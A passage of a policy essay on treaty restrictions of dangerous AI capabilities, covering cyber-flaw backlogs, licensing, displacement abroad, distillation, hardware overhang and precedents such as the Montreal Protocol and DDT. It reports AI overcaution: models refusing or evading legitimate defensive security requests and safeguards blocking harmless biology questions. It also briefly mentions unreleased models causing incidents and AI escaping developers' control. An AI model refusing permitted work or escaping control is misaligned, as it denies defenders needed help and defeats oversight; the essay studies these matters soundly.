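Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were on the way, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

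The backlog lasted through the summer. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of repairs at 97, out of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch. They showed 26,153 findings, of which about 2,500 had reached maintainers and 202 were marked as fixed, though Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of the flaws reported to maintainers. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also found that the model overrated their severity. Among flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated more than 90 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated about half that way.

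Companies with large security teams seem to have used early access to fix flaws quickly, which supports the case for licences. In open-source software, early access mostly produced a backlog of reported flaws. The companies that signed an industry letter in August called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Attackers who got an equivalent model that month would have found most of the reported flaws still unfixed.

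In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. Secrecy protects users until they have the fixes, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the programme works. A treaty could solve this by letting a few independent inspectors see the unpublished findings.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

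How much defenders would lose without a model like Mythos depends on what older models can do. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

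Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million of free use, and the same amount of searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

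The wording of a listing could affect which side it hinders more. A criminal has to find a flaw and exploit it, whereas a defender can often repair a flaw without building a working attack. If the newest models are mainly better at exploitation, a listing that covers only exploitation would hinder attackers more than defenders, who could still search for flaws with permitted tools. Defenders would lose something too, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that the flaw is real. It therefore raises fewer false alarms, which matters because defenders are short of people with time to check reports.

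### Safeguards that also stop defenders

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5 per cent. That is an average across all users, and people who work in security presumably trigger the classifiers far more often.

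Anthropic has published a list of what the classifiers should allow. Users can repair known flaws, read logs and study malicious software. They cannot carry out test break-ins, even with the owner's permission, or search for flaws that other widely available models could not find. The last rule reflects the race between attackers and defenders, since keeping defenders from finding a flaw achieves nothing if attackers can already find it with another model. A later version, Fable 5.1, lets everyone search source code for flaws, but Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, so it also blocks some harmless requests.

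The best measurements of the burden on defenders come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend live networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points.

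Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent of requests from everyone else. When the researchers removed the claim of permission from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have treated such claims as a trick, since a criminal can make the same claim.

These figures do not measure how many more attacks succeed because of refusals. A student can reword a question or look elsewhere, and a Fable user at least gets the weaker model's answer. An AI agent that defends a network by itself may have no such alternative. Attackers can switch to models without safeguards, so Campbell and colleagues are probably right that most of the burden falls on defenders.

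One proposal is for models to work out what a user intends and whether the user has authority. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes judging the technical content of each request, comparing the risk of an attack with the benefit to defenders. This method avoids relying on claims that nobody can check, but it still treats a hospital and a criminal alike if they ask for the same thing. Telling them apart requires checking the user's identity outside the conversation.

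Without such a check, a restriction on some users can cut off everyone. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security industry. A treaty that allowed licences but took effect before anyone could check them would also leave defenders without access.

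### Proofs that a program cannot crash

Defenders can also try to avoid a race with attackers by using formal verification. This method uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that a program will behave as intended on every input the proof covers. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

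Within the limits of such a proof, attackers have no crash to exploit, however good their tools are. The limits are fairly narrow because the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Software can also fail without crashing, for example by showing private records to the wrong person.

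Proofs help defenders much more than attackers, so the treaty conference would probably want to permit them. But it would have to word the listing carefully, because a ban on any AI system that discovers flaws without direction would also cover systems that write proofs. An attempt to prove that a program is safe can reveal why it is not, and Anthropic's models found flaws this way that had gone unnoticed for years.

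### The cryptographic weaknesses

Some weaknesses take much longer to repair than others. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and confirms who sent it. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Anthropic published them because no system in use was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because engineers were already moving to new algorithms, unless AI turned out to break all of the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

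In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They had told the US government before the announcement. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

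Here secrecy probably helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker would need the method, while most defenders only need to know that they should switch to a replacement that already exists. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, so partial disclosure also does some harm.

The December findings also count against a full listing. If a treaty had stopped both companies from testing what their models could do to cryptography, the weaknesses would still have existed, and defenders might have learned of them from an attack. Nobody knows how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could too.

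### Biology, where repairs take longer

A software company can send a finished patch to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. The first Covid-19 vaccines came faster than any before them, yet regulators didn't approve them until about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

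A short delay achieves much less in biology than in software, because an attacker can use a discovery about a dangerous pathogen almost immediately, while a defender needs much longer to turn it into a countermeasure. If a countermeasure takes two years, delaying attackers by nine months leaves people exposed for the other fifteen. A restriction would have to last longer to cover that gap, and scientists would need the restricted tools throughout to develop the countermeasure. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger than in software, and so is the case for licensing the right scientists early.

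Anthropic has been stricter about biology than about software. At its launch, Fable 5 passed nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. In a small test published on the site seconds0, its safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 from high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut diversions of biology questions by about 85 per cent.

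Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 to develop drugs. This is difficult for Anthropic because the same work can be used to treat people or to harm them. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from parts of a snake's venom.

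With the unrestricted model, Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and found strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. Blocking this use would delay new medicines, though by less than the tenfold figure suggests. If design took one year of a ten-year project, making it ten times faster would save about eleven months. In an epidemic, when regulators and manufacturers also work faster, design would take up a larger share of the total time.

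Whether attackers have substitutes depends on who they are. American intelligence agencies think several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those programmes have their own scientists, so losing access to a commercial AI model would presumably hinder them less than it would hinder a small group with little training. Restricting biological models therefore protects better against terrorists than against governments. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to models with looser biology safeguards.

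### Who can get a licence

By May Anthropic had also started a licensing scheme for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October. The program now has three tiers, all of which ban some uses outright, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
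| Red Team Access | Authorised test break-ins | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

The scheme addresses part of the critics' argument. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, and freelance researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply. Licensed users use the model through Anthropic's service and never hold a copy, so the company can cut off anyone who misuses it.

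Small firms find it harder to qualify for the higher tiers. A small testing firm without certain credentials, such as an industry accreditation, must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It must also show recent evidence of its work. Firms need separate approval to work for clients, which affects small hospitals and businesses that hire outsiders to protect them. These checks are sensible safeguards against impostors, but they favour firms with enough staff to handle the paperwork.

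Open-source maintainers mainly lack time, so a licence that helps them find more flaws adds to a backlog they cannot clear. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The smaller sum was for what maintainers need more, people to check reports and write fixes.

Defenders in poorer states may have the most difficulty getting access to restricted models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) described Project Glasswing as originally limited to a few major technology companies. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. When the US government relaxed its export controls later that month, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a licence at its discretion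 if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called such programmes a new centre of power in the industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

If a treaty made the restriction compulsory, a power company in a member country would have to give up unlicensed tools, and might then depend on a foreign firm and a foreign government for a licence. The conference of the parties could set common criteria for licences, with a right of appeal, and pay for repairs in countries that cannot afford them. Without such measures, poorer parties would bear more of the risk from a listing and have good reason to vote against it.

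Admitting more people also weakens the restriction. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, whereas Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Suppose each licence holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing its access or letting a criminal in. With 200 holders, the chance of at least one such case is about 18 per cent a year, while with 200,000 we would expect about 200 cases a year. Anthropic could stop many of them quickly, so a broad scheme might still be worth having, but it would be closer to general release with monitoring than to a restriction.

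### Evidence that would settle it

The number of flaws found is weak evidence of whether people are safer. The conference would need to compare serious break-ins at organisations with licences and at similar ones without. Anthropic admitted groups in April, June and October, so researchers could compare early and late entrants before and after each date, but the groups differ because the company chose the most important organisations first. A treaty's licensing body could run a fairer test if it had more qualified applicants than it could admit at once. It could draw lots for the first places and compare the winners with those still waiting.

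Organisers of student competitions could measure the burden of safeguards more directly by randomly assigning teams to an unrestricted model, a model with safeguards or an older model, and recording how long attackers stayed inside each network. For software repairs, the most useful figure is the time from the first report of a flaw until most users have installed the patch, which is longer than the time it takes to write the patch.

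Evidence about attackers is harder to get, since criminals do not report which models they use. Investigators could record signs of AI use in serious break-ins, and testers could check every few months whether freely available models had caught up with the listed capability. If those models caught up before most users had installed the repairs, licences would have given defenders too little time, and the conference would do better to spend money on faster repairs than to extend the listing. If they stayed well behind, even a slow licensing scheme would give most defenders time to act. These figures could replace the invented losses of 10 for a full listing and 3 for licences in the software example.

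## Whether restricted development moves elsewhere

Even a restriction that spares defenders achieves little if the forbidden work continues somewhere else. Displacement takes four main forms:

- Outside the treaty: developers move to a country that has not joined, or that country's own companies take over the work.
- In secret: a company or government inside the treaty carries on without telling the inspectors.
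- By an unlisted method: developers reach the same capability in a way that the schedule does not cover.
- Inside the company: developers stop releasing models that have the capability but keep using them internally.

A listing may close only one of these routes. A ban on public release, for example, does not restrict internal use.

### How displacement changes the calculation

In the software example, a full listing averts a loss of 50, costs 10 and breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent. If more work moved outside the treaty than the experts had allowed for, the listing would avert less, so the break-even probability would rise.

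| Loss averted by a full listing | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 12.5 | 80% |
| Less than 10 | None, because the listing always costs more than it averts |

A listing that averts 25 instead of 50 is harder to justify, but this does not make precaution incoherent. The paralysis objection requires a restriction that itself causes harm, and this one only does less good. The conference can still compare its options, though it may now favour a different one. If displacement also halved what licences avert, from 40 to 20, licences would be better than no listing at probabilities above 15 per cent. They would be better than a full listing at any probability, because the full listing would avert only 5 more and cost 7 more.

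Displacement creates a countervailing risk if the work passes from a careful developer to a reckless one. Suppose that, if the capability is dangerous, the listing averts a loss of 25 but the new developer's carelessness adds a loss of 15. The listing would then break even only if the capability were certain to be dangerous. The conference would still get clear advice to reject the full listing.

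### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how soon outsiders could take over restricted development. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January the best open models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on an index combining many tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

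The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Earlier tests by the British and American governments, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), similarly found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. In the earlier example of a race between attack and repair, the defender needed six months, so a lead of this size would be just enough.

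A model can do damage without matching the leading models. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The published fix points to the flaw, which removes much of the work of finding it. A listing that kept only the best systems away from criminals would not have prevented this.

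These gaps measure how long followers take to reach the present frontier, not how fast they would move beyond it if the leaders stopped and left them nobody to imitate.

### Copying the leaders' answers

Some followers imitate the leaders directly through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. How much Chinese companies rely on distillation is disputed, and it matters for a treaty because followers who depend on it would slow down once American companies stopped offering a listed capability.

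American security agencies think Chinese AI companies depend heavily on American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies got round regional blocks through resellers known as "transfer stations", and distillation is the core of their strategy.

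Some details of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out less than six weeks after Fable 5, which was unavailable for nearly three of those weeks. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, another developer can copy a capability through a public service within weeks.

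Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design were equally important.

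Each side has an interest in its own account, and the documents do not establish how much of the progress came from copying. Reuters notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power. So a listing would probably slow followers without stopping them. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reported that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models, so they too would lose something if the two countries cut each other off.

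### Chips, secret projects and cheaper methods

Most of the computing power that large projects need is in the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If both countries joined a treaty, less than a fifth of that computing power would be outside it. If China stayed out, its own chip production would not soon fill the gap, because Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

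Secret projects are harder to rule out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI considers smuggling unlikely to close the gap with the big American cloud companies, but a secret project could be much smaller than those companies.

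An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about a month to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the smuggled chips, the missing chips would be enough for six such runs at once. Anyone trying to overtake the leaders would presumably need far more chips, plus a building and power supply that are hard to hide.

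Better methods also weaken a limit on computation. Epoch AI estimates that the American model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Six months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch's index after training with roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little over 1 per cent as many. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi's developers may have saved computation by copying. Even so, a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year.

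The research restrictions and adjustable thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to keep restricted development from moving elsewhere. Defining a listed capability by what a system can do, however its developers built it, would also prevent developers from avoiding the restrictions by using unlisted methods, but inspectors could then act only on finished models.

### Models that stay inside the company

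Companies may also keep using a model that they withhold from the public. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff at both companies and other researchers have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

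Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Past incidents support Anthropic's point. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

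Keeping a model internal reduces some dangers, because criminals cannot buy access to it and rivals cannot collect its answers. But the system could still escape its developers' control, and a thief could still steal the weights. Keeping it internal also gives a few companies abilities that nobody else has, not even the organisations that defend power grids. The full listing in the software example would cover internal systems, but a schedule that restricted only release would encourage companies to keep their models internal, and outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

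### Whether chips would pile up during a pause

A related argument is that a pause only stores up progress for later. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models than before. Capabilities then rise very fast, or jump, until they return to their earlier trend. Writers on AI call the stored-up potential a "hardware overhang".

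A jump in AI capabilities could be more dangerous than steady growth. *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) to such very fast progress, because developers would have little time to examine a system, work out how to improve it and intervene.

The size of the jump is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about 16 times as large after a three-year pause and almost 100 times as large after a five-year pause. But companies that could not train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, so the growth would slow.

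Several replies question whether the jump would happen. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are not. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that progress has many bottlenecks and that a pause would slow several of them, so removing one restriction would not release everything at once. It also treats the recent chip shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump. A reader commenting on that post drew the opposite conclusion, because a shortage suggests that developers would use more chips if they had them. The reader expected three new generations of chips in three years to make each dollar buy 64 times as much computation. Nvidia's recent generations of the consumer chips in the example have each taken about two years, and at that pace the same reasoning gives a factor of eight over the same three years.

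AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* traces the disagreement to whether a leading company, after a pause, would catch up to where it would have been or just resume its old rate of progress. Resuming the old rate would preserve the time gained by the pause, while catching up would lose part of it and put the fastest progress at the end.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the overhang argument practically a non sequitur. It argues that making AI safe takes research that has to proceed step by step, and that building systems sooner does not speed up that research. The page adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's inconsistency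 is a reason to check whether companies that use the argument are themselves adding to the stock of chips, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The argument is strongest against a pause that limits training but not chip production, and that ends on a single day. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better AI chips, which would reduce the computing power that builds up during the pause. Parties could also lift the limit gradually. If chips allowed training runs 16 times larger than the limit and their capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, raising the limit fourfold each year would spread the increase over nearly six years. Listing a single capability, such as breaking into computers, would cause much less buildup, because companies would go on using new chips to train other models.

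### The American pause on risky virus research

Predictions that work will move abroad are difficult to check, as the American pause on gain-of-function research shows. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) defines gain of function as any change to a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity. But from October 2014 the government withheld new funds only from projects intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

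Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, described how the pause worked. Agencies told their contractors to stop, but could exempt urgent research case by case. Scientists with other funding received only a request to stop. The main funder sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts, compared with the 1,008 grants it had issued in the 2013 financial year alone. Writing five weeks after the pause began, Shea warned that research could move to countries with fewer restrictions, results could be delayed, and scientists could leave the field.

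Officials hoped to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until 2017. The pause unsettled some researchers. The NZ Herald described a bird flu scientist who told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, and opened a laboratory at Penn State in 2017.

In the best-known allegation, Senator Rand Paul in 2021 accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of supporting experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China in violation of the pause. According to ASBMB's *Gain-of-function research*, Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute concerned, denied that the experiments were gain-of-function research, and there is no evidence that NIH-funded work started the Covid-19 pandemic. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that officials had judged the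 work to fall outside the agency's definition. Some of the hybrid viruses used in the experiments later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice that carried human genes.

If Paul was right, American money paid for foreign research that the pause should have covered. That would be a failure to define or enforce the restriction, but it would not show that anyone moved a project to China because of it. Movement abroad was alleged but not shown. To show it, researchers would have to compare the number of such experiments inside and outside the United States before and after 2014, and find growth abroad that matched a decline at home.

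### Lewis's case against a biological agreement

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). These calls grew after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria.

He thinks governments negotiated over nuclear weapons because the Cuban Missile Crisis gave their leaders a common fear, and he sees no equivalent for AI. China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. It might enter talks only to hold back the United States, and he notes that in conventional arms talks it used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Any agreement without China would have limited value. Controls on biology also tend to spread too far because the equipment has so many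 uses, and earlier efforts even considered restricting breweries.

Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable to use, and that nobody has used one except on a salad bar and in a subway car. He overlooks the Japanese army's attacks in China around the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. He is probably right that AI does little to stop a weapon from infecting the people who release it. The risk of infection might deter a government more than a group that doesn't care about its own survival.

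He would prefer to supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But that treaty's main weakness is that banned work can move into secret projects. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast hidden weapons programme. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the treaty still lacks effective means of enforcement and has very few resources. An AI rule added to it would therefore need inspectors from elsewhere.

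His point about numbers is stronger. Agreement becomes harder as more governments join, but the work could move to any country that is left out. The concentration of the chip supply offers a partial solution, because the United States and China could start with a small agreement and use their control of supplies to bring in others.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

When one country restricts its exports, as the United States does with advanced chips, its customers may find another supplier. A treaty can commit all the main suppliers at once. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), the reasons for restricting trade with non-parties are that it encourages states to join and stops outsiders from enjoying a treaty's benefits without sharing the effort.

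The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known example. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of the first group of listed chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in 1993. It also provides for bans on imported products that contain the chemicals, and it required parties to study whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Parties must discourage exports of the technology for producing the chemicals and may not give new subsidies for such exports.

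The article makes two exceptions that an AI treaty could copy. Its limits on technology exports do not apply to equipment that helps to recycle, destroy or replace the chemicals. The AI equivalent would be tools for repairing software. A state that has not joined can also still trade if the parties find that it complies fully and has submitted the data to prove it. Another clause is useful for any treaty that adds items to its schedule over time. It treats a state as a non-party for each chemical whose controls the state has not accepted, so a government cannot join, refuse a listing and keep its trade in that item.

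Negotiators later disagreed about what these rules were for. According to Duncan Brack's study of trade under the protocol, some mainly wanted more countries to join, while others saw this as a side effect of stopping factories from moving abroad. Membership grew quickly, reaching 170 states by September 1999 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). The trade rules cannot explain all of this growth, because the protocol also gave developing countries money and more time to comply.

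That extra time let companies from rich countries keep making the chemicals legally through joint ventures in developing countries, and smugglers brought some of the output back. Among goods smuggled through some American ports, CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, were second in value only to narcotics. The industry estimated that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. DeSombre expected the problem to fade as people replaced old car air conditioners, and did not consider it a long-term threat to the treaty. If a full listing of AI hacking tools lost a fifth of its benefit in the same way, it would avert 40 instead of 50, and its break-even probability would rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

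Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips or rent computing power to non-parties, and could require both the buyer and the seller to report each sale. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI found consistent with smuggling. Comparing both reports for each shipment would reveal such gaps much sooner. Finished models are harder to control because people can send them abroad over the internet, so trade rules would do more to slow the training of new models than the spread of existing ones.

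## What existing treaty lists have done about the harms of listing

Trade rules can keep restricted work from moving abroad, but they don't help people who need the listed item. Governments have faced this problem for decades in treaties on chemicals, drugs, weapons and wildlife. In some cases they feared deaths whether they listed the item or not, so the strong precautionary principle would have forbidden both choices. They decided anyway, mostly by exempting some uses and occasionally by refusing to list the item.

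### DDT and malaria

DDT is a cheap insecticide that breaks down very slowly. Farmers once sprayed it over whole fields, and it spread into wildlife and human food. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where malaria mosquitoes rest, and one coat keeps killing them for months.

Governments finished negotiating the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg in December 2000, and DDT was among the first twelve chemicals it listed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000), South Africa supported precaution where it did not compromise public health or sound science. South Africa and Tanzania also said phasing out DDT depended on affordable alternatives.

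As a compromise, the Stockholm Convention's *Annex B* bans DDT in farming but lets governments use it against insects that spread disease. These governments must join a public register, follow WHO guidance, and use DDT only when they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The secretariat adds a country to the register without a vote, as soon as the country gives notice. Every country that uses DDT must report every three years on how much it used and under what conditions, and the conference of the parties reviews at least that often whether any country still needs it.

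This avoids the paralysis because most of the environmental damage came from one use and most of the benefit from another, so negotiators could ban the first and allow the second.

South Africa had a recent reason for its position. Health teams in the province of KwaZulu-Natal sprayed DDT from 1946 until 1996, when they stopped because residents disliked it (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012, *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*). They switched to pyrethroids, newer insecticides that seemed equally effective at the time. By 1999 a mosquito that experts thought they had eradicated from the area was back, and it was resistant to pyrethroids. The province returned to DDT in March 2000.

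| Year | Malaria cases in KwaZulu-Natal | What the province was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | About 600 | Spraying DDT |
| 2000 | 41,786 | Replacing pyrethroids with DDT from March |
| 2001 | 9,473 | Spraying DDT and using a new malaria drug from January |
| 2010 | 380 | Continuing with both |

The 1991–92 figure comes from Duffy and Mutabingwa's *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (2005), and the others come from Moonasar and colleagues. Deaths fell from 340 in 2000 to five in 2010.

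The harm in the table cannot all be attributed to banning DDT. The province stopped using DDT five years before governments adopted the convention, so no treaty was responsible. The standard malaria drug was also failing. Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* that it cured only 11 per cent of patients by 2000, while its replacement later cured 99 per cent. They say that nobody can accurately separate the effects of the insecticide and the new drug, because the province deliberately introduced them close together. Spraying also began across the border in southern Mozambique in October 2000.

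Duffy and Mutabingwa point out that the sharp fall in cases began after the DDT spraying and before the new drug, which suggests that DDT caused much of the fall. But malaria in the province usually peaks between January and May, so cases would have dropped after May 2000 anyway. And at least 40 per cent of homesteads in the area that Barnes and colleagues studied had western-style houses, which were still sprayed with pyrethroids because DDT leaves an ugly residue on painted walls. On this evidence, the loss of DDT probably contributed to a large epidemic, and its return probably helped to end it.

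The timing matters for a treaty on AI. In 1997 an expert committee would have found that the substitute worked, because the harm appeared only after the mosquitoes had adapted. If the treaty's experts checked only once, before a listing, whether hospitals could manage with older scanning tools, their answer might be right that year but wrong three years later because criminals had adapted. The DDT rule handles this well, since a country whose substitute fails can go back to DDT without waiting for the next conference.

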